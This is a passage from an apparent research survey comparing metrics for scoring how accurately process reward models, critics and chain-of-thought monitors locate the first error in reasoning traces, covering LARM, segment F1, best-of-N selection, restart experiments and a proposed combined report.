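If penalties depend on the use, researchers could pick the use that makes their monitor look best, so they should choose the penalties in advance. Sørbø and Ruocco likewise argue that whether most properties of a score are good or bad depends on the situation.

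### Traces without an error

Segment recall divides by the number of labelled errors, so it is undefined on a clean trace. *Bridging Semantics and Geometry* (2025), which trains a model to outline objects in aerial and satellite images, addresses a similar problem. When there is no object to outline, it sets the IoU reward to 1 if the model outlines nothing and 0 if it outlines something. If traces were scored this way, a monitor that never flags anything would average 0.9 on a set where 90% of traces are clean.

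*Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) gives a correct verdict of "authentic" an adjustable weight and scores edited images by IoU. A lower weight reduces the reward for reporting no error, but someone has to choose the weight. An evaluator could also score clean traces separately, using a detection score. This is simpler and works well, provided that readers see both scores, since the localization score alone would not show D's false alarms on clean traces.

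### Nine properties from anomaly detection

Anomaly-detection researchers have defined requirements like these formally, so it is possible to prove whether a score meets them. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* examines 37 scores and shows that none has all nine of the properties below. An alarm here is an unbroken run of flagged points, which in a trace would be a flagged segment.

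| Property | Which scores have it | Does it suit reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding part of an error beats missing it | F1, point-adjusted F1 and composite F-score, but not range-based or affiliation F1 | Yes |
| A second, later alarm in the same error lowers the score | None | Only if users treat each alarm as a new mistake |
| An extra false step lowers the score, even without a new alarm | One, with some settings | Yes |
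| Fewer false alarms are better, whatever their length | None | For reviewers, but not for trainers |
| The position of a false alarm within a correct stretch doesn't matter | F1, point-adjusted F1 and composite F-score, but not range-based or affiliation F1 | Not when labels are uncertain |
| Avoiding a false alarm matters more than covering more of an error | Point-adjusted F1 and composite F-score, but not F1 | Often, for debugging |
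| Flagging more of an error raises the score, if it adds no alarm | F1 and range-based F1, but not point-adjusted F1 or composite F-score | Only if inherited errors count |
| An earlier first alarm within an error is better | Average detection delay, but not F1, point-adjusted F1 or range-based F1 | Yes, for debugging and restarts |
| Replacing a late flagged step with an earlier one in the same error is better | Range-based recall, but not range-based F1 | Yes, for debugging and restarts |

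F1 lacks the third property only in a minor case: when no flag is correct, the score is already zero, so another false flag can't lower it. It matters more that none of the F1 scores in the table has either timing property, because the start of an error is usually what a developer most wants to find.

The fourth property can suit one user and not another. It ranks one false alarm covering steps 1 to 4 above two separate false alarms on steps 1 and 3. A reviewer who opens each alarm would agree, because they would be interrupted once instead of twice. A trainer who penalizes flagged steps would disagree, because they would be penalizing four correct steps instead of two.

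The properties assume that the labels are correct, users act on every alarm, and anomalies are rare and separate. Reasoning traces often violate the first and third assumptions. Errors are not rare in the audio benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, where about 41% of the steps are wrong. Labels can also be uncertain. If experts are split between steps 5 and 6, a flag on step 6 is clearly better than one on step 12, even when the official label is step 5.

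The researchers also construct a score, LARM, that has all nine properties. Each error that the monitor finds earns

(1 + α) / 2^k

where k is the number of alarms within the error and α, between 0 and 1, is higher when the monitor flags more of the error, especially its early steps. LARM averages this over all errors, counting missed ones as zero. It then subtracts 2 for each false alarm and up to 1 for each correct stretch that contains false flags.

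With the default settings, and positions counted from the start of each error, the worksheet scores are 0.375 for A, 0.734 for B, 0.602 for C and −6.39 for D. A monitor that flags nothing gets 0, so the score heavily penalizes flagging everything. But B still beats C, because C's gap at step 7 splits its flags in part (a) into two alarms. A single flag on step 4 scores −2, the same as one on step 12, so a monitor that always missed by one step would do worse than one that flagged nothing. The score also has no lower limit, so D's result on one worksheet would cancel out six perfect scores.

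### Requirements that conflict

Partial credit for near misses helps a monitor like D that flags everything, because some of its flags are close to every error. This is why affiliation F1 ranks D above A. D can also benefit if the evaluator counts each mistake once and each flagged segment once. To prevent this, the evaluator has to consider how much correct text the monitor flagged. If it measures that text in steps, the score again depends on how the trace is divided into steps.

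In the table, "tie" means a single flag gets the same score wherever it falls outside an error. "In text" means the score can meet the requirement if the monitor marks the text itself and the evaluator measures overlap or distance in characters or tokens.

| Score | Separates wrong from right | Flagging everything doesn't pay | Closer flag never scores lower | One mistake counts once | Survives a new step cut | Can treat early and late differently | Works on clean traces |
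|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROCESSBENCH F1 | yes | yes | tie | first mistake only | no | no | yes |
| Tolerance window or distance | yes | depends on width | yes | first mistake only | in text | if signed | no |
| F1 over steps | yes | no | tie | no | in text | no | no |
| WindowDiff | no | no | not near the ends | yes | partly | no | D scores perfectly |
| Segmental F1, IoU of 0.5 | yes | yes | tie | yes | in text | no | no |
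| Range-based F1 | yes | no | tie | yes | in text | within an error | no |
| Point-adjusted F1 | yes | usually | tie | no | in text | with a deadline | no |
| Affiliation F1 | yes | no | yes | yes | in text | no | no |
| LARM | yes | yes | tie | yes | no | within an error | with a small fix |

No score meets every requirement. A more complicated formula might meet more of them, but the right way to score early flags would still depend on how the flags are used. Flagging a step before the error is harmless if someone restarts from that step, but not if they penalize it.

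### Does a better score mean a more useful monitor?

One common test of a PRM's usefulness is best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the evaluator checks whether the top-scoring solution is right. *SCAN* (2025), a method for training PRMs from noisy labels, scores each solution by its lowest step score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product of the step scores for some PRMs and the lowest step score for others.

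Neither calculation uses the location of the error. Step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 have the same minimum and the same product as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, although they point to different steps. A PRM could therefore put every error in the wrong place and still select the right solutions. This may be why the IPVRM versions that Gao and colleagues trained ranked in opposite orders on PROCESSBENCH and best-of-N.

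Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, ask which kind of mistake harms best-of-N more. They use "false positive" for a wrong solution or step that the PRM accepts, which is a missed error in the terms used for monitors. If a share p of the solutions is right, and the PRM accepts every right solution and a share a of the wrong ones, then accuracy with a very large N approaches

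p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the limit is 81%. If the PRM rejects some right solutions but accepts no wrong ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missed errors cap performance, while false alarms only slow its improvement.

That contrast is sharp only when a PRM makes a single kind of mistake. If it accepts 10% of wrong solutions and also rejects half of the right ones, the limit falls from 81% to 68%. So false alarms also lower the limit, unless the PRM never accepts a wrong solution.

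The PRISM training method reduced the share of wrong steps that a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The overall PRMBench score rose only from 65.5 to 68.0. A small model trained with rewards from the PRISM-trained PRM reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% using the original PRM, but its accuracy was slightly lower on two harder sets. These results are weak evidence about localization, because PRISM changed the PRM's judgements of individual steps throughout.

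**Restarting at the located step.** This use depends directly on location. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* compares restarting failed attempts at the step the model itself names with restarting them at a random step. Both methods sample four continuations from the chosen point and train on them alongside four fresh attempts.

Random restarts did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Restarts at the named step gave the best results on 7 of 10 benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and 6 of 10 for OLMo-3-7B. Qwen's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, was 74.9% with restarts at the named step and 69.6% with random restarts, but on olympiad mathematics the two were nearly equal (25.5% and 25.7%). On coding problems, training with restarts at the named step reached the same pass rates in a third to half of the time.

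The researchers also compared the named steps with the first errors found by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the restarts came after the first error and so kept it. At least one of the four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of the restarts with a clean beginning and 16.3% of those that kept an error. Late restarts succeeded 57% as often as clean ones, but exact matching would give late flags no credit. Part of the gap may be because the model locates errors more accurately in easier problems, which it is also more likely to solve on a second try.

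Comparing with random restarts matters because a second attempt can succeed by luck. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of repairs to failed agent runs, cites evidence that many apparent repairs succeed this way, so it measures the gain over simply sampling again. Likewise, D's flag on step 1 is no better than having no monitor, because restarting from step 1 means starting over.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* raises a more basic doubt about whether the labels are worth matching. The researchers resumed a coding agent many times from points in its failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. At 66% of the steps that four model judges had labelled as the first mistake, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

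The researchers then tested a rule that abandons a run at a chosen step and starts again with the remaining budget. Expected success rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when they chose the step from the measurements, and fell by 0.03 to 0.08 when they used the judges' labels. The comparison favours the measured step, because the researchers used an average of 331 continuations per run to find where restarting would raise expected success, while the judges were only looking for a mistake. Even so, closer agreement with first-mistake labels would not have been a reliable sign of a better monitor for this use.

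**Acting during a run.** False alarms do much more harm here than in best-of-N, where rejecting one good solution leaves others to choose from. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail, with an AUC of 0.94. A predicted failure triggered either a rollback of the agent's last action or a warning. On HotpotQA, one agent's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even under the best of these settings.

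Let p be the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Acting on the critic helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail at least 82% of the time for the critic to help. The agent failed 89% of the time, and its success rate rose slightly with the critic.

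*RESCUE* finds a similar gap with robots. The monitors passed the usual detection and timing scores in 61 of 75 comparisons. But in all 15 comparisons of the cost of finishing each task, stopping and resetting at the monitors' alarms was worse than never intervening. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it became worse than never intervening. These limits depend on the cost of a reset, which would often be lower for software.

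**Training on located steps.** In Liu and colleagues' household-task tests of SCOPE, general advice at every step did only 2.3 points worse than targeted corrections. Removing the initial training that teaches the model to find errors and write corrections lowered success more, from 98.4% to 92.2%, but removing the reward for shorter runs lowered it almost as much, to 93.0%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of location. General advice differs from targeted corrections in both content and placement, and the initial training teaches two skills at once. A cleaner experiment would keep the corrections the same, attach them one, three or ten steps too early or too late, and measure how much success falls. The results would show how much credit a score should give a near miss.

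A flag on exactly the right step may be less helpful than an explanation of the error. *LEAF* (2026) restarted robot agents after failed attempts and varied the information they had about the failure. Telling them the failure's hidden cause raised recovery from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra. A localization score doesn't measure whether a monitor has identified the cause correctly.

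### A combined report

No published work appears to have scored PRMs, critic models or chain-of-thought monitors with WindowDiff, segmental F1 or similar segmentation metrics. The character matching of translation errors comes closest. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which locates faults in chains of document searches, offers a simpler precedent by reporting exact accuracy, accuracy within one search and average distance side by side. The following report is therefore a proposal, assembled from parts that researchers have tested elsewhere:

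- **Detection.** Recall on flawed traces and specificity on clean ones, as separate figures.
- **Exact hit.** The share of all flawed traces in which the earliest flag is on the first error, with unflagged traces counted as misses.
- **Distance in text.** The shares of early and late flags, and the median number of tokens between flag and error in each direction.
- **Segment F1.** Overlap in characters, with the IoU threshold stated. If annotators have recorded which steps only inherit an error, the evaluator leaves those steps out.
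- **Baseline.** The exact-hit rates of random guessing and of the best rule that uses only position.

Here is what the localization figures would look like for the worksheet if every step had 100 tokens and the same number of characters.

| Monitor | Exact hit | Distance from first error | Segment F1, all wrong steps | Segment F1, inherited steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
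| B | no | 100 tokens late | 1 | 0.667 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |
| D | no | 400 tokens early | 0 | 0 |

C scores best or ties for best on every measure except segment F1 over all wrong steps, where failing to flag step 7 lowers its score.

Researchers who report many figures could emphasize whichever one favours their monitor, so they should name the main one before testing. For restarts, the main figure could be the share of flawed traces with an exact or slightly early flag. For debugging, it could be the share of those traces in which the error lies within a fixed amount of text after the flag.

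Researchers could then check whether these figures predict anything useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-N results for reward models that judge whole answers. A similar study of localization would run the same restarts with many monitors and compare each figure with the gain over random restarts.
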